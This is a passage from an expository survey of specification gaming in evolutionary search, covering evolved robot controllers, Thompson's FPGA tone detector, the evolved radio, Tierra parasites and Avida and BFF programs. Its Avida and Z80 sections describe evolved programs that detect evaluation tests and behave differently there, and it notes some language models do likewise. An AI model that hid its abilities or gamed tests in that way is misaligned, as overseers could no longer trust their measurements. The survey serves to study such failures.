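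Two years earlier, in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey had tested whether random noise could make simulation more reliable. They built a simulation of the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot, from careful measurements of its sensors and motors. They evolved controllers in the simulation with no noise, with the amount they had measured on the real robot, and with twice that amount. For each of two tasks, they did five runs at each noise level and transferred the resulting controllers to the robot. The table shows the average marks out of ten for how good the behaviour was in simulation and how closely the real robot matched it.

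| Noise in simulation | Avoiding obstacles: quality | Avoiding obstacles: match | Seeking light: quality | Seeking light: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Double | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

The measured amount scored best on every criterion. The experimenters assigned the scores themselves, and each average covers only five runs, so the exact differences mean little. The individual failures are better evidence, because they show what went wrong.

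In a simulation without noise, one controller circled the arena by always turning exactly 90 degrees. The real robot never turned by exactly the same angle twice, so it drifted off course and hit objects on the side where its controller ignored the sensors. In a simulation with double noise, another controller could move toward a light only when random fluctuations raised the readings of two sensors at the same moment. The real sensors were too steady for this, and the robot jittered from side to side. Noise ruled out an exploit that needed precision, but too much noise made a different exploit possible.

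The type of noise matters as well. Simulations commonly gave each sensor independent noise, but Meeden found in *Bridging The Gap Between Robot Simulations And Reality* (1998) that some groups of real sensors vary together. When she included this correlation in a simulation, the evolved behaviour transferred better.

How much noise helps also depends on how many times the search tests each candidate. Suppose a legitimate solution always scores 6, while an exploit scores 20 in one in ten random versions of the simulator and 0 in the rest. The exploit's true average is 2, but with one test per candidate, it beats the legitimate solution 10 per cent of the time. With two tests, a single success brings its average to 10, so it wins 19 per cent of the time. With ten tests, it wins about 1 per cent of the time. Jakobi and colleagues used two tests per candidate and noted that more would have measured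 robustness better but made the runs longer.

Jakobi later argued that a simulation can be crude as long as it keeps controllers from relying on its inaccurate parts. The designer models the few interactions between robot and environment that the task requires, such as how the infrared sensors respond to a nearby wall. Everything else in the simulation varies at random from test to test, so a controller that depends on it will often fail. The modelled interactions also vary a little, because no model of them is exact.

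Jakobi tried this on a Khepera robot that had to perform a simple memory task, and on a larger robot that had to tell a triangle from a square by sight and steer toward the triangle. In both cases, controllers that scored reliably well in simulation also worked very robustly in reality. But the method requires the designer to know which parts of the simulation are unrealistic. Cheney's team, for example, would have had to think of varying the time step independently of body size.

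Another approach is to test a few controllers on the real robot during the search and measure how far each one's behaviour departs from the simulation. The experimenters use these results to estimate the mismatch for the untested controllers, and the algorithm selects for both a high score in simulation and a small estimated mismatch. The designer doesn't need to know in advance what the simulator gets wrong, but the estimates are least reliable for behaviour unlike anything the robot has tried.

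## When circuits are evolved on real chips

Testing candidate circuits on real hardware avoids simulator errors, but the evolved circuits can come to depend on accidental properties of that hardware. The best-known example is the tone-detecting circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved at the University of Sussex in the mid-1990s. It became famous mostly through retellings that get some of the details wrong.

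### A timing task without a clock

Thompson's chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), whose circuit layout depends on settings that a computer loads into its memory. It had 64 rows of 64 cells, and each cell computed a simple logical function of signals from its neighbours. Thompson reports in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* that he used only a 10 × 10 corner. The settings for those 100 cells, 1,800 bits in all, served as the genome. No setting could damage the chip, so the algorithm could try any of the 2¹⁸⁰⁰ possible genomes (a 542-digit number).

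The circuit had to tell apart two tones, square waves of 1 kHz and 10 kHz, by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A designer would normally time the waves with a clock, or with a capacitor that charges through a resistor at a known rate. Thompson provided neither, and the chip's cells responded within a few nanoseconds, around 100,000 times faster than the waves' cycles, so many people thought the task was impossible.

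To score a circuit, the equipment played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. During each burst t, it added up the output voltage to give a reading iₜ. The score was:

fitness = (1/10) × | k₁ × (sum of iₜ for 1 kHz) − k₂ × (sum of iₜ for 10 kHz) |

The score is high when the output is mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other, and the absolute value means it doesn't matter which is which. The constants, k₁ = 1/30,730.746 and k₂ = 1/30,527.973, correct a small fault in the measurements. A circuit that copies its input to its output is high half the time for either tone, so it should score zero. Judging by the constants, the equipment read such a copy about 0.7 per cent higher at 1 kHz. When Thompson set both constants to 1, this difference was enough to cause the search to get stuck on these useless circuits.

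He had also tried scoring only whether the output counted as high or low, but this failed because small improvements earned no credit.

### From noise to a clean signal

The population had 50 members. Each generation kept the best member unchanged and filled the other 49 places with offspring, which averaged 2.7 mutations each. Each test took five seconds, so the run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. Thompson watched the best circuit's output on an oscilloscope, which displays voltage over time.

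| Generation | Output for 1 kHz | Output for 10 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Constantly high | Constantly high |
| 220 | Copy of the input, with a rapid ripple | Copy of the input, with a rapid ripple |
| 650 | High, with occasional low pulses | Copy of the input |
| 1,400 | Mostly high, irregular | Mostly low, irregular |
| 2,800 | Low | High, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | Low | High |

Thompson remarks that some of the intermediate waveforms would look absurd to a digital designer. The transistors in a digital chip's cells amplify strongly, so their signals normally swing all the way to high or low, and designers can treat them as 1s and 0s. This works only if the signals have time to settle, and one purpose of a clock is to give them that time. Without a clock, the cells could also act as analogue amplifiers, with voltages between high and low. The score rewarded any arrangement that separated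 the tones, whether or not it followed the rules of digital design.

Secondary accounts disagree about how long the search took. *Whatever happened to evolvable hardware?* gives 3,500 iterations, Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) gives just over 4,000 generations, and Lehman and colleagues give 5,000. Each number matches a different point in Thompson's account. The output first looked perfect in a photograph from generation 3,500, but rare spikes remained until around generation 4,100. Thompson let the run continue and analysed the circuit from generation 5,000, a choice he describes as arbitrary.

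### The cells with no connection

Thompson wanted to know which of the 100 cells mattered. He first traced every path of wires and cells that led to the output, which ruled out about half the circuit. He then wrote a program that picked a cell at random, fixed its output at 0 or 1 and tested the circuit. If the circuit performed worse, the program released the cell; otherwise, the cell stayed fixed. Some effects were too small for the automatic test, so Thompson also watched the oscilloscope for minutes at a time to catch rare spikes.

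Only 32 cells mattered, and a few of these had no connected path to the output. Holding one of the unconnected cells in the top left corner constant had a small effect, such as stray pulses or a slight delay when the tone changed. Doing the same to one at the bottom right severely damaged the circuit's performance, although the output of that cell's logical function was not connected to anything. Two working connections also passed through the cell to other parts of the circuit.

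Damn Interesting puts the total at 37 and reports that disabling any one of five unconnected cells destroyed the circuit's ability to tell the tones apart. In Thompson's account, only the bottom-right cell had an effect anywhere near that large. The website also says the cells most likely acted through magnetic fields. Thompson suggested electromagnetic coupling or the shared power-supply wiring, but did not show that it was either.

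### What the later analysis explained

Thompson and Paul Layzell, a colleague at Sussex, later re-examined the circuit and found that it responds to the length of each input pulse, which is 500 microseconds for the 1 kHz tone and 50 for the 10 kHz tone. When the input goes high, the feedback loops in most of the circuit settle into fixed states within 20 nanoseconds, and nothing further seems to happen until the pulse ends. Yet the output is correct within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end, so the circuit somehow measures the pulse's length while appearing inactive.

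This was so odd that they checked it in several ways. Power consumption fell to its idle level during the pulse. They routed signals from each feedback loop off the chip, one at a time, and saw no activity. They also built a detector on the chip for pulses too short to observe from outside, and it found none.

They then went back through the evolutionary run to the first circuit that responded to frequency at all. After a pulse, it oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. Its logic diagram was identical to that of its immediate predecessor, which didn't respond to frequency. The mutations had changed only details that don't affect the logic, such as the source of an input that a cell doesn't use.

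In the final circuit, the pulse's length affects the first 100 nanoseconds of oscillation in one part, and the other parts turn this difference into a steady output. Thompson and his colleague understood the second step well enough to simulate it, but they could not explain how the silicon retains information about the pulse's length. Neither a simulation of the whole circuit nor a copy built from separate chips could do the task. They ruled out several explanations, including heat from the circuit itself, and guessed that an unidentified stray capacitance slowly charged or discharged during the pulse.

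The analysis partly explained the unconnected cells. They all lie on or beside the paths that carry signals between the parts, and small changes to the delays on these paths caused similar faults in the simulation. The cells therefore seem to fine-tune the delays. The analysis also gave a reason to trust the circuit over long periods, although no test during evolution lasted more than five seconds. Each high pulse returns the logic to the same fixed state, so slow changes in its behaviour are unlikely to build up.

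### Moving and heating the circuit

Chips of the same type differ slightly, and so do areas of the same chip. Thompson loaded the final population into another 10 × 10 region of his chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7 per cent, but another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score there. After 100 more generations, performance was perfect again. When he moved this new population back to the original region, its best circuit also got worse, but another member worked perfectly.

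These results are milder than the usual story. Even Layzell (1998), in *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'*, wrote that the circuit failed to work on another area of the chip. The circuit did perform worse on a different chip of the same type, so a factory could not simply copy the design. But the populations contained variants that suited different pieces of silicon, and a short search could adapt them.

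Temperature also had a gradual effect. During evolution, the chip stayed within about 5 degrees of 31 °C, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range. Thompson then heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. At both temperatures, the output for one of the tones flickered to the wrong value a small fraction of the time. Lehman and colleagues describe the circuit as working only at the laboratory's temperature, which is roughly right but overstates how sharp the limits were.

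Whether this circuit counts as a valid unexpected solution depends on the goal. Thompson wanted to see whether this corner of this chip could do the task, and it could. If the goal had been a design for every chip of that type, the same circuit would be an exploit, because the algorithm scored it on only one chip.

### An oscilloscope that became a component

Most of an FPGA's cells are hard to reach with measuring equipment, so Layzell built a test bed called the evolvable motherboard. Its roughly 1,500 electronic switches could connect plug-in components such as transistors in any combination. Experimenters could attach a probe to nearly any point in the resulting circuit.

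Layzell began with NOT gates, which turn a low input into a high output and vice versa. One of them evolved from random genomes in 2,500 generations and looked almost perfect on the oscilloscope. But the algorithm had not connected it to the 0-volt supply line, so it should not have worked. Its current reached 0 volts through the oscilloscope, and the gate stopped working when Layzell unplugged the instrument. It didn't depend on its particular transistors, because its score hardly changed when he swapped them for others of the same type.

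### The evolved radio

Layzell's next, harder task was to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave. Engineers usually set an oscillator's timing with a capacitor, but large capacitors are difficult to build into chips, so Layzell supplied ten transistors and no capacitors.

In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell describe a score with three parts: how strong the output signal was, how close its frequency came to the target, and how steady the frequency was.

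fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|), if f is above 60 Hz

fitness = a, otherwise

Here a is the average strength of the signal and f is its average frequency. The lowest and highest measured frequencies are f_min and f_max, so their ratio is 1 for a perfectly steady signal. The constant k converts frequency into the units of the measuring equipment. Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so Layzell had to reward the strength of any signal, even noise, to get the search started.

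The equipment took 20 samples, 100 microseconds apart, so each test lasted 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency of 25 kHz. Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 per cent of the target. Some other circuits scored highly, but an oscilloscope showed only weak signals that changed frequency rapidly. These circuits seem to have been amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, and the waves were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score.

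A radio needs an aerial, and the motherboard's metal tracks served as one. The tracks led to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms, which let them pick up very weak signals. In many of the circuits that didn't oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close, which confirmed that the inputs were extremely sensitive.

These circuits were exploits, since Layzell wanted circuits that generated waves and got circuits that received them. He had already guarded against two similar problems. The 60 Hz limit kept the hum of the 50 Hz mains supply from counting as oscillation. He also used a separate converter to measure the frequency, which prevented aliasing, in which a fast wave looks like a slower one because the samples are too far apart. For example, a wave of 1,100 Hz sampled 1,000 times a second gives the same readings as one of 100 Hz. The second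 precaution was sensible, because the circuits in *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), a study of oscillators evolved on FPGAs, did exploit aliasing. They met the scoring criterion while oscillating at a multiple of the target frequency.

The successful oscillators had hidden dependencies too. Swapping the transistors for others of the same type changed the frequency by up to 30 per cent. Some oscillators worked until someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. When Layzell reloaded these circuits, they worked with the iron on or off, but only if he set the switches in their original order. Setting them in that order probably left an electric charge somewhere that the circuits needed to start.

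Bird and Layzell argue that a search in simulation could not, in practice, have produced the radio. A programmer has to decide in advance which signals can affect a simulated circuit, and nobody would have included those from the computers on the next desk. Bird and Layzell know of only one earlier device that built a new kind of sensor in this way, which the cybernetician Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. He put electrodes in a dish of iron salts, where metal threads grew along the paths of the current, and increased the current whenever the dish responded as he wanted. In about half a day, the device could distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one.

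Their argument holds for physical signals that the programmer leaves out. A simulation can still contain things its author didn't intend, such as the faults that Sims's creatures exploited, but these are properties of the program and don't add information about the outside world.

### Testing on several chips at once

The remedy is to test each candidate circuit under more than one set of conditions. Thompson planned to use about ten chips from different batches, hold them at different temperatures, vary the supply voltage and score each circuit on how well it worked across all the chips. The chips could run in parallel, so the tests would take no longer than on a single chip.

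Testing on several chips can prevent a circuit from winning because of one chip's quirk, while repeating the test on that chip cannot. Suppose that a circuit scores 10 on chips with a certain quirk and 0 on all others, while a sturdier circuit scores 6 on every chip. If the experimenter's only chip has the quirk, the first circuit wins however many times the test is repeated. Repeated tests average out random noise in a simulator, but they don't remove the effect of the quirk. With ten chips, the first circuit has the higher average score only if at least seven have the quirk. If each chip independently has a one-in-five chance of having it, the probability of that is less than 1 in 1,000.

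The calculation covers one quirk, but a search tries many. The search will tend to find any quirk that most of the ten chips share, which is a good reason to choose them from different batches.

Layzell considered other remedies. Changing the temperature of a single chip during each test was impractical, because the chip could not heat and cool quickly enough. Restricting the search to parts that don't respond to temperature would rule out too many useful circuits, and Thompson's sensitive circuit had evolved even on standard chips with a wide temperature range. Layzell thought the only practical solution was to test each circuit on several chips at different temperatures, but he worried that this would also prevent the search from using interesting physical effects. A circuit that works on all the chips can't rely on the exact value of a property that varies from chip to chip.

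Thompson later created controlled test conditions for this purpose and called them the Evolvatron. Another option is to let each circuit adapt to its surroundings. Researchers working on electronics for space missions have restored failing circuits at up to 280 °C by evolving them again on the hot chip. This requires the evaluator to stay with the circuit after it goes into use.

A population may also be more robust than its best member. One of Layzell's NOT gates used eight transistors and failed if he removed any one of them. But whichever transistor he removed from the board, at least one of the 50 circuits in its population still scored above 75 per cent of the maximum. He suggested a manufacturer could load a whole population onto each device and pick the circuit that worked best there.

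### Repeating the work on newer chips

This line of research largely stopped when Xilinx discontinued the type of chip Thompson used. Makers of later FPGAs kept the format of the chips' settings secret, so experimenters could not evolve those settings directly. Work resumed after engineers decoded the format for the Lattice iCE40, a cheap modern chip.

Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, first measured how much these chips differ. They loaded a simple oscillator, designed by hand rather than evolved, onto four chips of the same model at room temperature. Its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a difference of nearly 6 per cent.

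They then evolved an oscillator on one chip and moved it to three others. Two gave no output, and the third oscillated at a very different frequency, about 30 kHz. Heating the original chip to 62 °C greatly raised the frequency before the output dropped to zero. Normal behaviour returned when the chip cooled. This circuit was much more fragile than Thompson's, although the tasks and chips were too different for a direct comparison.

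The circuit was also a poor oscillator on its own chip. The score counted how many times the voltage rose past a threshold in one second, so the circuit could score well with unevenly spaced pulses, which is what it produced. Its frequency strayed from the target by up to 100 Hz. Whitley and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including a test too short to enforce regular timing.

A year later, *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reported a successful replication of the tone experiment itself on an iCE40. The original result therefore did not depend on a lucky chip or a peculiarity of the Xilinx design. The paper's method also loads new circuits more than 130 times as fast as earlier approaches.

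### An unlisted resource in software

Programs can rely on unstated conditions too. Babak Hodjat and a colleague evolved sets of rules for a multiplexer, a device that uses some of its inputs, called the address, to choose which of its other inputs to pass on. One solution seemed to have too few rules to work. Lehman and colleagues report that the experimenters suspected a scoring bug, tested the solution on every possible input, and found that it was right every time. It relied on the order in which the software evaluated the rules.

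A small example shows how order can replace explicit conditions. Suppose that two address digits select one of four inputs. If each rule has to make sense by itself, each must check both digits, for a total of eight checks. If the software stops at the first rule that applies, four checks are enough:

1. If both digits are 0, pass on the first input.
2. If the first digit is 0, pass on the second input.
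3. If the second digit is 0, pass on the third input.
4. Pass on the fourth input.

The second rule doesn't need to check the second digit, because the first rule already handles the case where both are 0. The same rules in reverse order would always pass on the fourth input.

The exhaustive test proved that Hodjat's solution was valid for that software. Like Thompson's circuit, it might fail on a system that worked differently. But the order of evaluation is the same on every computer that runs the same software, while each chip is slightly different.

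Rule order, stray capacitance and radio waves had three things in common: variation could produce candidates that used them, using them raised the score, and they stayed the same throughout testing. Where one of these conditions was missing, the evolved solution depended on the feature less, or not at all. With a clock, many of the analogue effects in Thompson's chip would not have influenced the output, because the signals would have settled before the next step. The frequency of Layzell's oscillators depended on the exact properties of the transistors, but his NOT gate only had to switch between high and low, and it worked equally well with other transistors. Temperature affected Thompson's circuit, but the circuit tolerated the whole 10-degree range over which the temperature drifted during the run.

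The third condition is the easiest for an experimenter to change, but ordinary good practice discourages changing it. Researchers keep their equipment and surroundings constant so that they can compare scores fairly, which also lets circuits come to depend on accidental features of the laboratory. Researchers can vary the features they think of, as Thompson planned to do with chips, temperatures and voltages, but they may miss others, as Layzell did when he considered mains hum and aliasing but not the computers nearby.

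## When programs compete and copy themselves

In an artificial life system with no set score, a program succeeds if copies of it persist. That depends partly on the programs around it, so the conditions it faces change whenever its neighbours do. If an experimenter adds a test, the test becomes part of the environment, and the programs can adapt to it too.

### How Tierra works

Tierra is a simulated computer whose memory can hold 60,000 machine instructions, the basic commands a processor carries out. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) started each run with a single hand-written program of 80 instructions, called the ancestor, which could only copy itself.

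Every program has its own simulated processor, and the system gives each one a short turn. When programs fill about 80 per cent of the memory, a routine called the reaper starts removing the oldest. Programs that make errors move closer to the front of its queue. The system also flips one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copy, which is about one mutation in every 12 to 31 copies of the ancestor. Other random changes are rarer.

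Almost any random change breaks a program written in ordinary machine code, so Ray designed a language with only 32 instructions and an unusual way of finding locations in memory. A jump instruction in most machine code gives the numerical address of its destination, but in Tierra it gives a template, a short pattern of two kinds of blank instruction, written here as 0 and 1. The processor searches outward in both directions for the complementary pattern, with 0s and 1s swapped, and continues from there. Ray took the idea from biological molecules, which find each other by matching shapes.

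A program can write only to its own memory, but it can read and run instructions anywhere. A search for a template can therefore end in a neighbouring program's memory.

### From one changed bit to a parasite

The ancestor marks its beginning with 1111, its copy routine with 1100 and its end with 1110. It reproduces in four steps.

1. It finds its beginning and end, and subtracts one address from the other to get its length.
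2. It reserves a block of memory of that length.
3. It calls the copy routine, which copies the genome one instruction at a time.
4. It divides, and the copy receives its own processor.

A one-bit mutation can change the copy routine's marker from 1100 to 1110, which marks the end of the genome. The mutant then calculates its length as 45 and copies only its first 45 instructions, so its offspring has no copy routine. When the offspring calls the routine, it finds no match in its own genome and searches the surrounding memory. If an ancestor's copy routine is within range, usually 200 to 400 instructions, the offspring's processor runs that routine and copies its own 45 instructions.

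The offspring is now a parasite. It has little more than half as much code to copy as its host, so it reproduces faster when every program gets equal processor time. It harms the host only by competing with it. When hosts become scarce, the parasites' searches fail, they accumulate errors, and the reaper removes them. The hosts then recover, and the two populations rise and fall in cycles.

Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions, which took less than an hour on Ray's laptop. Lehman and colleagues report that Ray had expected to spend perhaps years adjusting the system, but complex ecologies appeared the first time it ran without crashing.

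### Immunity, hyper-parasites and cheaters

Some 79-instruction programs evolved resistance to the parasite. When Ray placed one parasite between two of these programs, its descendants soon died out, although the same parasite could coexist with the ancestor indefinitely. A 51-instruction parasite then overcame the resistance. It differed from the original parasite by a single change, which replaced one instruction with seven. Ray tested 14 other parasites of the same length, and none could invade.

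Other hosts evolved into hyper-parasites, which exploit the fact that parasites run their hosts' code. Normally, a parasite's processor returns to the parasite's code after using the host's copy routine. In a hyper-parasite, the routine jumps to the hyper-parasite's reproduction loop instead. The code there recalculates the hyper-parasite's location and length, which overwrites the parasite's values in the processor. From then on, the parasite's processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite.

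Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction, which left communities of closely related programs. Programs of 61 instructions then evolved in these communities. They could reproduce only next to a similar program, because part of their self-examination ran through the neighbour's code. Later, cheaters of only 27 instructions occupied the space between such neighbours and captured the processors passing between them.

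Each of these strategies depended on an earlier one. A hyper-parasite's trap was useless without parasites, and cheaters needed cooperating neighbours. No designer could have listed these strategies by examining the ancestor alone. But they all depended on a rule Ray had written, which let programs run one another's code.

The parasites also affected which other programs survived. Ray ran a community of 20 host types, each a different length, with mutation switched off. After 30 million instructions, only the eight shortest remained. When he repeated the run with the 45-instruction parasite added, 16 types survived, including the parasite. This was a single comparison, but it suggests that parasites can preserve hosts that would otherwise lose to shorter competitors.

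### Robots that misled one another

Sara Mitri and colleagues evolved groups of small two-wheeled robots, real and simulated, to find food and avoid poison. Large red lights represented both food and poison, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. Each robot also had a blue light that the others could see. Lehman and colleagues report that under conditions expected to favour altruism, the robots evolved to signal the location of food, for example by lighting up when they reached it.

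In some cases, once robots had evolved to treat blue as a sign of food, competing robots evolved to show blue at the poison. This deception can work only up to a point because it depends on accurate signals, much as Tierra's parasites depend on hosts. Suppose that a fraction q of blue lights mark food, worth 1 point, and the rest mark poison, which subtracts 1 point. Following a blue light then earns 2q − 1 points on average, which is positive only if more than half of the lights mark food.

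In other experiments, robots competed for food, and the team expected them to leave their lights off. Some still lit up when they found food, but they drove behind the food, where the others could not see the light. Lehman and colleagues cite a personal communication for this behaviour, so the evidence is weaker. Neither behaviour exploited the score, because the robots did find food. The experimenters had misjudged how competition would affect communication.

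### The Avida organisms that stopped during tests

In Avida, an organism reproduces by copying its genome one instruction at a time, and each instruction has a small chance of being replaced by a random one. The calculations that earn it extra speed use numbers that the system supplies. (Other experiments use these rewards to study how complex functions evolve.)

Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, was studying evolution at high mutation rates. In related work that Caltech described, 12 pairs of organisms competed at a range of mutation rates. In every pair, higher rates shifted the advantage to the organism that reproduced more slowly, apparently because mutations did it less harm. Ofria wanted to study this robustness without the effect of the rewards, so he tried to stop replication from getting faster. After each mutation, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate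 in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

Replication rates stayed constant at first, then began to rise. Lehman and colleagues explain that the test always supplied the same input numbers, and organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. These organisms passed the test and then replicated quickly in the normal environment. Ofria's earlier account in the magazine Discover (2005), in which the organisms stopped processing numbers, differs slightly, but either response would have hidden the improvement.

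The organisms did not need to understand that they were in a test. A rule as simple as "stop if the input is this number" would have been enough. The test deleted every mutant whose improvement it could detect, so only improvements that it could not detect spread. (Some language models also behave differently when they recognise a test.)

Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates still rose, because organisms evolved to perform the rewarded tasks only some of the time.

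### Why performing half the time pays

Suppose an organism performs a task with probability p each time it has the chance. It passes the test only if it happens not to perform there, which has probability 1 − p. In the normal environment, its extra speed is proportional to p. Its expected benefit is therefore proportional to:

p(1 − p) = ¼ − (p − ½)²

The squared term is never negative, so the benefit is highest when p is ½.

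| Chance of performing | Chance of passing the test | Relative benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

An organism that could recognise the test would never perform there and always perform elsewhere, for a relative benefit of 1. Randomising the inputs cut the highest possible benefit to a quarter of that. Repeating the test would reduce the benefit further but not remove it. With k independent tests, an organism that performs with probability p gets a benefit of p(1 − p)ᵏ, which is highest when p is 1/(k + 1). Nine tests would favour organisms that perform a tenth of the time, with a benefit of about 0.04.

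The model includes the extra speed but not the loss of offspring to the test. If every offspring were tested, performing the task occasionally would be an advantage only if the task more than doubled replication speed. Ofria's system tested only mutants, so exact copies of a mutant that had passed kept its advantage without further risk.

The method that finally worked tracked replication rates along each line of descent and deleted, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. Because the system no longer relied on a separate test to predict how an organism would behave, an organism could not benefit from replicating faster without being detected.

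### Counting steps without a sensor

Ofria also worked on the study that produced the step-counting organism described earlier. In *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution of a Complex Odometric Behavior*, Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues (2013) placed self-replicating programs in environments where good decisions required information about past experience. The environments did not reward counting directly. Counting only helped an organism avoid the small penalty for taking one step past the end of the trail.

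A step counter evolved in only one population, which shows that it could happen but not how likely it was. Like the organisms that recognised Ofria's fixed inputs, the counter depended on something that stayed the same each time.

### Replicators that nobody wrote

Tierra and Avida both start with a hand-written program that can copy itself. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started instead with 131,072 random strings of 64 bytes. Each string was a program in BFF, a tiny language in which only 10 of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, some of which copy a byte from one place to another. In each round, or epoch, the system joined random pairs of programs, ran each pair as a single program and split the result in two. Programs could overwrite themselves and their partners, but the system had no fitness function and no built-in reproduction.

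Self-replicating programs took over in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs. Compressing the whole population revealed a takeover, since many copies of one program compress far better than random bytes.

The team also tested whether the replicators had been there from the start. Replicators took over within 128 epochs in only 3 of 1,000 runs. When the team added one hand-written replicator at the start, it took over within 128 epochs in 22 per cent of runs. With no random mutation and a fixed pattern of pairings, replicators still took over in about half of the longer runs. The team concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs modified themselves and one another.

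Two years later, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), a group that included some of the same researchers, revised this conclusion in *BFF*. They built a detector that could identify a replicator before it spread. It runs a program through five rounds of copying with random partners, repeats this several times, and checks whether most of the program's bytes survive. The table shows the average number of programs they tested before finding the first replicator.

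| Source of the programs | Programs tested |
|---|---|
| Programs that interact | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that interacting programs write shortly before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can set the reading and writing positions one program length apart, so the program copies each byte to the same position in its partner.

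Letting programs interact produced replicators about six times faster than uniform random sampling, but random sampling with a better mix of bytes was faster still. The best mixes relied on the researchers' knowledge of which bytes were useful, but they still show that interaction is not an especially powerful way to find replicators. Replicators do need interaction to spread, because a program can copy itself over another only when the two interact. The 2024 experiments detected replicators only after they had spread, so they could not separate interaction's effect on finding replicators from its effect on spreading them.

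Random search had found replicators before. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) credits John Koza with finding them among random Lisp programs and then evolving them further.

Whether replicators arise depends heavily on the programming language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also used a version of Forth in which a single byte can copy itself, and replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the shortest replicator they could write took 60 bytes, though a modified version of the language allowed one of 25 bytes. When the team added either replicator by hand, it often took over, but none arose from random programs in billions of executions. The chance that 25 random bytes match one particular sequence is about 1 in 10⁶⁰. Many other sequences might also work, which would improve the odds, but the comparison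 with Forth suggests that short replicators are much easier to find.

### Random programs that learned to tell a test from ordinary running

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) added a task to this kind of system. They started with 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes, written in the machine code of the Z80, a real processor. A test checked whether each program could calculate a given polynomial for three inputs. Passing raised a program's chance of interacting with another program from 0.3 to as much as 1, but the program still needed its own copying code to spread. Programs evolved that could both copy themselves and calculate the polynomial.

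The first successful replicators filled all 32 bytes with copying instructions, which left no room for the task. As they spread, the number of solved tasks fell. It rose again when replicators that used a compact block-copy instruction took over. When the team removed this instruction and some similar ones from the language, programs evolved a loop that copied one byte at a time.

The team also penalised programs for using many steps in the test. A program that passed after k steps, out of a maximum of 512, interacted with probability:

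1 − C × k/512

C sets the size of the penalty. If C is 0.3, a program that uses every step has a 70 per cent chance of interacting, while one that stops after 50 steps has a 97 per cent chance. Programs therefore evolved to stop as soon as they had the answer.

In a minority of runs, programs also evolved to distinguish the test from an ordinary interaction. The system placed the test input, a number from 0 to 15, in a storage location called register D, but it always set D to 0 before an ordinary interaction, so a non-zero value meant a test was under way. Some programs halted early if D was not 0 and otherwise ran their copying code. This became more common as the penalty increased, though the correlation across 800 runs was weak (0.21).

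These programs had to solve the task to benefit, so the test still measured that ability fairly, but it did not measure how many steps they used when copying themselves. Ofria's test failed more seriously because the organisms' behavior hid the replication speed it was meant to measure.

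## How variation and representation shape what is found

An evolutionary search may be far more likely to reach one solution than another with the same score, because it can select only from the candidates that mutation and recombination produce. The representation, the rule that turns a genome into a candidate, affects which candidates those are.

### Robots that spun toward a light

In *Embodied Evolution*, Watson, Ficici and Pollack (2002) put eight small two-wheeled robots in a pen with a lamp in the middle. Each robot's genome held four whole numbers from −8 to 7, the parameters of a tiny neural network that set the speed of each wheel. The network's only input was which of the robot's two light sensors received more light. Robots that often reached the lamp broadcast mutated copies of their numbers by infrared, and less successful robots nearby tended to accept them.

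The textbook solution, from Valentino Braitenberg's book *Vehicles*, is to turn toward the brighter side. The team tuned a network by hand to do this, and the robot wove toward the lamp in gentle curves to the left and right. In many of the evolved populations, the robots always turned in the same direction and changed only how tightly they turned, so they approached the lamp in loops. A few robots reversed into the lamp.

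Lehman and colleagues report that spinning fills an extremely large part of the genome space, while the textbook solution, which needs a delicate balance, fills a tiny part. There are only 16⁴, or 65,536, possible networks, so it is easy to count how many turn each way.

| Behaviour | Networks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Always turns the same way | 45,800 | 70% |
| Turns toward the brighter side | 6,580 | 10% |
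| Turns away from the brighter side | 6,580 | 10% |
| Does not turn for at least one sensor reading | 6,576 | 10% |

The rows group networks by how they move, whether or not they reach the lamp. Some networks in the first row circle forever without reaching it, and many in the second drive backwards or turn on the spot. Among networks that always drive both wheels forward, those that turn one way outnumber those that turn toward the light by only about three to one (2,842 to 903).

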